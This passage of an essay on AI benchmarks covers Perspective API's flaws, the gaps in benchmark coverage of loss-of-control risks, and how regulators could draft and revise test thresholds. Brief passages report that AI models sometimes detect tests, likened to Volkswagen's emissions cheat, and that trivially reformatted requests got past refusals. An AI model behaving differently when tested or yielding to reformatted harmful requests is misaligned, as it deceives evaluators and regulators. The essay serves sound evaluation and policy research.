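RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from 2020, shows a different danger of shared measures. It gives a language model the beginning of a sentence and checks whether the continuation is abusive, using Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each text a "toxicity" score from 0 to 1.

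Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They attribute its success to its price, speed and simple score, to Google's name, and to its launch in 2017, when governments were pressing websites to remove abuse. After HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, also adopted Perspective, researchers had a further reason to use it, because other people's results were in the same units.

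The validity of Jigsaw's Perspective API was doubtful from the start. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators of its training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of that definition. The service also scored each text without its context, so it could not distinguish an insult from a joke between friends. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33 out of 1, where F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses.

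Jigsaw also retrained the software from time to time without numbering the versions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in 2023, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the prompts had not changed. The order of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity ranking changed too. A developer comparing a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for progress in safety.

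Researchers used the service both to clean training data and to grade models, which makes its mistakes hard to notice. An early version wrongly marked harmless sentences about gay people as toxic. A developer who filters out those sentences may get a model that avoids the subject, and the same software will then give that model a better score for avoiding it.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help people study the old results, but nobody will be able to produce a comparable score for a new model.

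### Who gains from a high score

Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Companies spend that much because high scores help them attract customers and investors. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned with OpenAI's money. The two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI used the test to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that it did train on them, but readers of the announcement should have been told who paid for the test.

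Interests like these explain how a test gets promoted better than they explain where it came from. University researchers built MMLU and Chatbot Arena, and companies began to advertise their scores later. These interests explain the official measures even less well. Makers of self-driving cars mostly disliked disengagement reports, though Cruise boasted about its results. A computing-power threshold gives the companies above it extra duties.

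Companies may also gain authority from the tests themselves. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were agreed technical standards. In most industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, such as how strong a seat belt must be, and a test then checks whether a product meets it. In AI, a laboratory often publishes a test before anyone has agreed on what counts as good enough, and the test is used in place of a standard. A company that writes tests for child safety or election misinformation can present itself as an expert on them. Because there is little agreement on which test suits which purpose, a company can also choose the ones that make it look good.

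Abdu and Jacobs support this with examples of what companies and officials have said, but they give no evidence that the language changed a legislator's mind. Some of the examples can also be read more charitably. Abdu and Jacobs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the Senate that AI testing was in its infancy and needed funding. They treat this as an argument for delaying regulation, but it could equally be an accurate description of the tests.

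Agreement doesn't make a measure valid either. Four federal agencies agreed on the four-fifths rule, and some thirty governments used MTOPS. Abdu and Jacobs don't claim that agreement is enough, and they reject the idea that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem. Their argument is most useful as a warning that the word "standard" suggests a measure has already been agreed on and checked.

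### The lack of anything better

Branford and Kraft, who are harsh critics of benchmarks, accept that people keep using them partly because there is no better alternative. Two of the seven cases fit this explanation well. Until robotaxis had driven tens of millions of miles, nobody could compare their serious crashes with those of human drivers. A regulator can't test a model before it exists, but can ask how much computation its developer plans to use.

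The explanation is less convincing for the four-fifths rule and medical exam questions, because better but more expensive measures were available. The federal guidelines already described how to check whether a hiring test was valid, but the people who put the rule into software copied only the ratio. Researchers can test medical chatbots with real patients or members of the public, but this costs far more than running a set of exam questions.

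Tests that are already available may also have little to do with what a regulator needs to know. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act, lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, with the listed capabilities and tendencies that each question tested.

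No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Only 5 tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 tested cyberattacks. By contrast, more than 100,000 tested the tendency to make things up. The researchers then grouped the labels under four major risks:

| Risk | Relevant labels | As a share of all questions |
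|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The exact percentages are unreliable. One question can have several labels, so 88.2% isn't the share of questions about manipulation. Most of that figure comes from counting ordinary factual questions as tests of whether a model makes things up, on the grounds that it might answer them wrongly. The researchers also decided which labels belonged to which risk, because the code doesn't specify this. The MMLU total of 115,700 is more than seven times the size of the exam, apparently because it includes nearly 100,000 training questions that come with the download.

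Gemini agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but some of its labels are hard to believe. It marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although the exam consists of academic questions, such as one about tendons in a hummingbird's tail.

The zeros are more convincing, since an academic exam is unlikely to contain a hidden test of whether a model can copy itself. But the researchers chose only six benchmarks, leaving out coding tests and specialised work such as METR's, some of which is confidential. The study is good evidence that one can learn almost nothing about loss of control from a high score on the best-known public tests. It doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control, and the gap is hardly a fault in MMLU, which was designed to test knowledge.

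### What a shared imperfect measure is good for

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks as some of the most influential "coordination devices" in AI research. Researchers who agree on a test can compare methods without repeating each other's experiments, and can see which ideas fail. DARPA adopted benchmarks for this reason after years of promises that nobody could check. A shared test also lets a small laboratory show that its method beats a famous company's.

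Dave and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which high scores attract money, the money pays for work on higher scores, and media coverage strengthens the effect. Most of their paper is a computer simulation of developers, funders, journalists and regulators, so it suggests how this might happen but isn't evidence that it has.

A measure doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for comparisons. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too low still shows who is heavier and whether somebody is losing weight. A scale whose error changes from person to person is useless for close comparisons. Of the seven cases, the time horizon is most like the first scale, because an error that stretches every task length by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Exams also work well for comparisons over long periods. GPT-4's score on MMLU was almost twice GPT-3's, a difference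 far too large for faulty questions to explain.

Disengagement rates are the second kind of scale. Their errors differed from company to company, so they were largest in comparisons between companies, which were the ones journalists wanted to make. Computing-power thresholds have become more like this kind of scale as training methods have diverged.

A weak test may also be better than the available alternatives. Perspective detected hate speech poorly in realistic tests but still did better than models built by academics. Without exams or Arena, an official would probably rely more on company announcements. A rough measure can be useful if its users treat it as rough and follow it with something better. The four-fifths rule and computing-power thresholds make sense as first filters, but New York's hiring law requires no further test after the ratio.

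### What seven flawed cases can show

Studying only weak tests can make fame look more important to adoption than it is. Suppose there are 400 tests. Half are famous, half are valid, and the two qualities are unrelated, so there are 100 tests of each combination. Institutions adopt every test that is famous, valid or both, which makes 300, including 100 adopted for their validity alone. Someone who studies only the weak tests in use will find 100, all famous, and may wrongly conclude that a test must be famous to be adopted.

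The four-fifths rule and computing-power thresholds show that a weak measure can enter official rules without being famous, and the Turing test shows that fame alone isn't enough for adoption. But the seven cases can't show how much fame, simplicity or commercial interest raises a test's chances of adoption, or whether weak tests spread more easily than good ones.

To find out, researchers would need to start with a large group of tests, including forgotten ones, and judge their validity without knowing which had become popular. Some of the data already exist. Ott and colleagues recorded how widely thousands of benchmarks were used but didn't rate their validity. The review of 445 language-model benchmarks recorded whether their makers offered evidence of validity. Matching benchmarks across the two collections would at least show whether those with better evidence were used more widely.

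## How regulators could avoid or undo lock-in

Regulators will have to choose measures long before anyone finishes studying why only some tests spread. They can still make a bad choice less likely and easier to correct. This is easiest before a test appears in any rule, while nobody has money, staff or legal rights tied to it.

### Deciding what the test is for

Suppose a legislature wants developers to get a licence before they release AI models that are dangerous at hacking. Its staff could look for a hacking benchmark and pick a cut-off. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend starting further back. Most of them work at Microsoft Research, and they adapt a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. It has four levels:

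1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "dangerous at hacking".
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as the ability to help an untrained person shut down a hospital's computers.
3. The instruments are the tasks, scoring rules and graders.
4. The measurements are the scores.

AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without writing a definition in between, which makes it hard to tell exactly what a score measures. A written definition also lets more people take part. A hospital manager may have no opinion about a scoring program but can easily see that a definition leaves out the theft of patient records.

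Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to recheck validity whenever they use a test for a new purpose. They admit that nobody can say definitively how much evidence is enough, but they ask for more when the stakes are high.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the test. Its example is GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer similar multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, a developer would also need results from other subjects and from open-ended questions. A claim about general reasoning would need much more, such as good results on logic puzzles and agreement with other tests of reasoning.

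The hacking licence involves a similar series of claims. If a model breaks into 7 of 10 simulated computer networks, and the ten were a fair sample, it will probably do about as well on similar simulations. It is much less certain that the model could help an amateur break into a real hospital's network, although researchers could test this on real networks with the owners' permission. Whether the model's release should need a licence is a policy judgment that no test can settle.

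The policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) proposes that developers who want to deploy AI in critical areas such as healthcare should have to state which claims their evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. Regulators could also require themselves to publish such a statement whenever they adopt a threshold.

For some risks, nobody can yet compare test scores with outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses Salaudeen's framework to judge the evidence that AI could escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity because no established measure exists to compare the tests with. A regulator worried about such a risk has to act on weaker evidence, which is a reason to start with lighter duties.

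Anyone planning to put a benchmark into a rule should at least find out what score a useless system gets, which takes almost no effort. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

### What each mistake costs

Even a fairly good test makes mistakes, and how many are acceptable depends on what happens to the models it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 models are hazardous, and a test flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 harmless models. It misses 2 hazardous models, and only 8 of its 26 flags, or 31%, are correct.

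This test is quite useful as a first filter. Fewer than 3% of the 74 unflagged models are hazardous, and a flagged model is about 11 times as likely to be hazardous as an unflagged one. But the test shouldn't be used as a final verdict, because more than two-thirds of the flagged models are harmless.

If a flag requires the developer to fill in a form and answer questions, at a cost of €50,000, the 18 unnecessary forms cost €900,000, or about €112,000 for each hazardous model caught. If a flag means a ban, and a harmless model is worth €50 million to its developer and users, the 18 unnecessary bans cost €900 million, or about €112 million for each hazardous model caught. The bans might be worthwhile if each hazardous model would do €1 billion of damage, but not if it would do €10 million. The form is far easier to justify, although it prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

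The regulator can also move the cut-off. The table gives invented but plausible results for the same 100 models.

| Cut-off | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Hazardous models missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 45 | 0 | 18% |
| Middle | 8 | 18 | 2 | 31% |
| High | 5 | 3 | 5 | 63% |

The low cut-off is reasonable for requiring a form but would be absurd for imposing a ban. The high one makes a ban easier to defend but leaves half the hazardous models on the market. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid conclusion if the cut-off doesn't fit the consequences of a wrong classification.

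Adding a second, more expensive examination usually works better than relying on a single cut-off. Suppose experts study the 26 models flagged at the middle cut-off, recognise 7 of the 8 hazardous ones and clear 17 of the 18 others. The regulator would then restrict 8 models, 7 of them rightly, but would miss 3 hazardous models instead of 2.

These figures also depend on how common hazardous models are. If 10 of 1,000 models were hazardous, the same test would flag 8 of them and about 198 harmless ones, and only 4% of its flags would be right. A regulator can't assume a test will work as well on next year's models as it did in the original study. The study may also be imprecise. If a test catches 8 of 10 hazardous models, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

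Caban also proposes that the minimum agreement required between graders should rise with the consequences of the score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a company may release a system or has complied with the law. This is sensible, although, as Caban points out, graders can agree perfectly even when the test is distorted.

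### Redrafting a threshold clause

A legislature can choose a good test and still write it into law in a way that makes it hard to replace. Consider this invented clause:

> A model that scores 70% or more on CyberTest 2026 is a hazardous model. Nobody may release a hazardous model without a licence.

This clause defines the danger as a test score. If the questions leak, or if a new method lets a dangerous model score 60%, only the legislature can correct the law. A better version would put the construct in the law and the test in guidance:

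A law could define a hazardous model as one that could enable a person without specialist training to seriously disrupt an essential service by a cyberattack. The regulator would have to issue guidance that sets levels on two different kinds of measure, and publish its evidence that models above these levels are more likely to be hazardous. If a model reached either level, its developer would have to notify the regulator and let it test the model. If a model reached both levels, the regulator would have to presume that it was hazardous, and the developer would need a licence to release it unless the developer showed that the model did not meet the definition. The regulator could require a licence for any other model if it showed in writing that the model met the definition. The guidance would expire after two years unless the regulator published a new comparison of scores with outcomes. After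 expiry, the notification and testing duties would continue at the old levels, but the presumption and the licence requirement based on it would end. If the regulator's scientific panel reported that a measure had failed, the regulator would have to amend the guidance within 90 days or publish its reasons for not doing so.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 use the two measures differently. Suppose each measure catches 80% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among the original 100 models, the "either" rule would catch nine or ten of the hazardous models and also flag about 32 harmless ones. The "both" rule would catch about six and wrongly flag about four. Developers would have to notify the Authority of about 42 models but would need a licence for only about ten.

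This advantage shrinks if the two measures are wrong in the same ways, as two written exams probably would be. Paragraph 2 therefore specifies measures of different kinds, such as an automated test and a trial in which amateurs attempt attacks with and without the model.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 let the Authority correct errors both when the threshold covers a model it shouldn't and when it misses one it should cover. Without paragraph 5, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid all obligations, however dangerous the model was.

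The deadlines matter as much as the power to amend. The EU can change its computing-power threshold without a new law, but it hadn't done so by spring 2026. Paragraph 7 would at least require officials to explain such a delay.

An expiry date also needs a fallback. If every duty lapsed, companies would benefit whenever the Authority was short of staff or late with its review. Under paragraph 6, the expensive duty stops but the cheap one continues, which gives the Authority a good reason to finish the review.

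### Checking the measure in use

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026), also recommends a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, so that a benchmark becomes invalid unless someone periodically revalidates it. The article also proposes regular independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives.

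The reviewers would look for four warning signs: scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading systems with similar scores, gains on the test without gains in real use, and test material in training data. When a measure failed, they would ask why it had seemed adequate, and only then choose another. For example, a regulator might replace MMLU with a harder exam. Gasser and his co-authors would also have the regulator ask whether any exam could measure what the regulator wants to know.

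A count of road deaths keeps its meaning even when carmakers try hard to reduce it, so not every measure decays under pressure. Measures that track harm less directly are more vulnerable, and a regulator with few staff should review those first.

Gasser and his co-authors offer American medical devices as an existing model. They say guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a "predetermined change control plan" for devices that use AI, though "requires" is probably too strong, since FDA guidance normally consists of recommendations. The plan sets out in advance what changes a company will make to the device, how it will validate them and how it will assess their effects. It covers changes to the device rather than to the FDA's own tests, but a regulator could write a similar plan for a threshold, naming the data that would prompt a change and the method for choosing a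 new level.

Gasser and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that monitoring of AI systems after release was still underdeveloped and lacked even a common terminology. This is a serious obstacle because regulators can't compare test scores with outcomes unless someone records the outcomes.

Even with good records, a regulator will learn little about the models it bans, since they cause no incidents. It will also tend to overlook hazardous models that passed the test. Random audits of the models that passed can help find these, but the audits have to be fairly large. In the earlier example, 2 of the 74 unflagged models were hazardous. If inspectors closely examined 20 at random, they would have only a 47% chance of including at least one hazardous model. With 37 models, the chance would be 75%.

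Regulators also need to check that systems behave the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. AI models sometimes show signs of detecting tests too, and can do so without instruction from their developers.

Someone must also have the job of noticing when a measure has failed. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institute RAND, proposes a standing group of independent researchers to update the EU's standards for evaluating general-purpose AI. The group would sit within one of the expert bodies created by the AI Act. The paper warns that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field. Such a group would be useful, but officials can ignore advice, so the law should also specify who has to respond and by when.

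### What official bodies recommend

Much of this advice now appears in official guidance, almost all of it voluntary. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, completed its first best-practice document on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It advises them to decide why they are testing, define precisely the construct they want to measure, explain why the chosen tasks represent it, and record what the test leaves out. It also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score.

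These are good habits, but the document doesn't cover how to interpret results, which a regulator must do to turn a score into a duty. It also excludes studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks, tests of how models tend to behave, and most tests of AI agents. To set a threshold, a regulator needs a theory of how the quality being measured could lead to harm. In an earlier summary, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network listed as an open question whether evaluations should use such theories, called "risk models".

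NIST took comments until the end of March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices that the network was still citing as a draft in July. In August NIST proposed a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST's newest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, concerns uplift, meaning how much a system improves what its users can do. For the hacking licence, uplift measures the danger much more directly than an exam score would.

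NIST has also begun to run tests. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that its new programme will grade models on exclusive data, which should make leaked questions less of a problem.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, says in *AI benchmarking* (2025) that benchmarks need clear documentation, well-defined tasks, regular updates, a connection to real-world abilities and protection against gaming before anyone relies on them. It wants policymakers to help determine which benchmarks meet these conditions. A summary paper on the same research, *AI Benchmarks*, is more pessimistic and concludes that benchmarking "may be ill-suited" to giving policymakers the assurance they need.

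None of these documents is binding. The binding rule is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. Under the EU's code of practice, these evaluations must also be internally valid (the result is correct for the test conditions), externally valid and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they meet their legal duties. These requirements all apply to developers' evaluations, and none obliges lawmakers to show that a threshold is valid before adopting it.

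### Certainty, cost and comparability

Companies can reasonably object that "seriously disrupt an essential service" is not as clear as "70% on CyberTest 2026". A developer may spend a year and a lot of money on a model before learning whether it needs a licence. The redrafted clause reduces this problem by keeping numerical levels in the guidance, and the Authority could promise to apply new levels only to models whose training starts later. Some uncertainty would remain, mainly because of paragraph 5, but a number in a statute would also leave some, since developers can disagree about how to run a test or count computation.

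Cost is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a test when its results have larger consequences. In the earlier example, each unnecessary ban costs €50 million, so a €10 million validation study would pay for itself five times over if it prevented one. The same study would not be worth its cost if the test could only lead to a form, because all 18 unnecessary forms together cost only €900,000.

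Demanding too much evidence can also protect the status quo. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a very high standard of proof for regulation makes it harder to gather the information that good regulation needs. This is a strong argument for letting regulators impose reporting duties even when the evidence is fairly weak. It is a much weaker argument for bans, which do more harm when they are wrong and produce less information.

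Frequent revisions also make it harder to follow progress over time. A regulator can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, as METR did when it enlarged its set of tasks. If models that scored 70% on the old test typically score 55% on the new one, officials can convert a 70% cut-off to 55%. The conversion works only if both tests measure roughly the same thing. If the new test is better because it measures something different, it is more honest to start a new series and keep publishing the old one while it remains useful.

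The hardest objection to answer is that every revision gives companies another chance to weaken the rule. California dropped its disengagement reports after the industry objected, and an expiry date would guarantee such a dispute every few years. Companies also have expertise that governments need. In October 2026 Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risks of AI models, the first from its partnership with a government testing centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). An agency that relies on the benchmark should have someone without a commercial interest check it, though Scale's involvement doesn't make it bad.

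Regulators can make lobbying more visible by publishing every submission and requiring as much evidence to loosen a threshold as to tighten it. This is impossible when the testing framework is secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell whether its tests were valid or who had influenced them.

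### Regulating without benchmarks

Some critics think better drafting can't solve the problem. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators shouldn't base approval on benchmarks at all. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers at 100 kilometres per hour, engineers can expect it to do so at 60, because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may agree to a slightly different version. When Stanovsky and colleagues made trivial changes to the formatting of requests in a safety benchmark, models that had refused often complied.

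They would regulate uses of AI instead. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human in charge and audits of what the system actually does. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising documents, would need warnings and disclaimers.

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but considers it a mistake either to trust evaluations or to ignore them. Manheim thinks even a bad evaluation is better than policy made with no evidence. To be useful, an evaluation needs enough information about what the testers did, enough context to interpret the result, and a clear idea of how to act on it.

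Stanovsky and colleagues argue convincingly that passing a benchmark doesn't prove a model is safe. But they discovered the problem by running a benchmark in 20 different formats, which shows that tests can still provide useful information. A regulator could require developers to do the same and report the worst result. This would reveal some clearly unsafe models, though it still wouldn't prove that the others were safe.

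Regulating uses makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, because the hospital is known and inspectors can visit it. It works less well for the hacking licence, since a criminal who downloads a model won't register the use or appoint a human supervisor. In that case, the regulator has to judge the model before its release, which requires some kind of test. Audits of real-world use also depend on measurement, because somebody has to decide which outputs count as errors and how many to examine.
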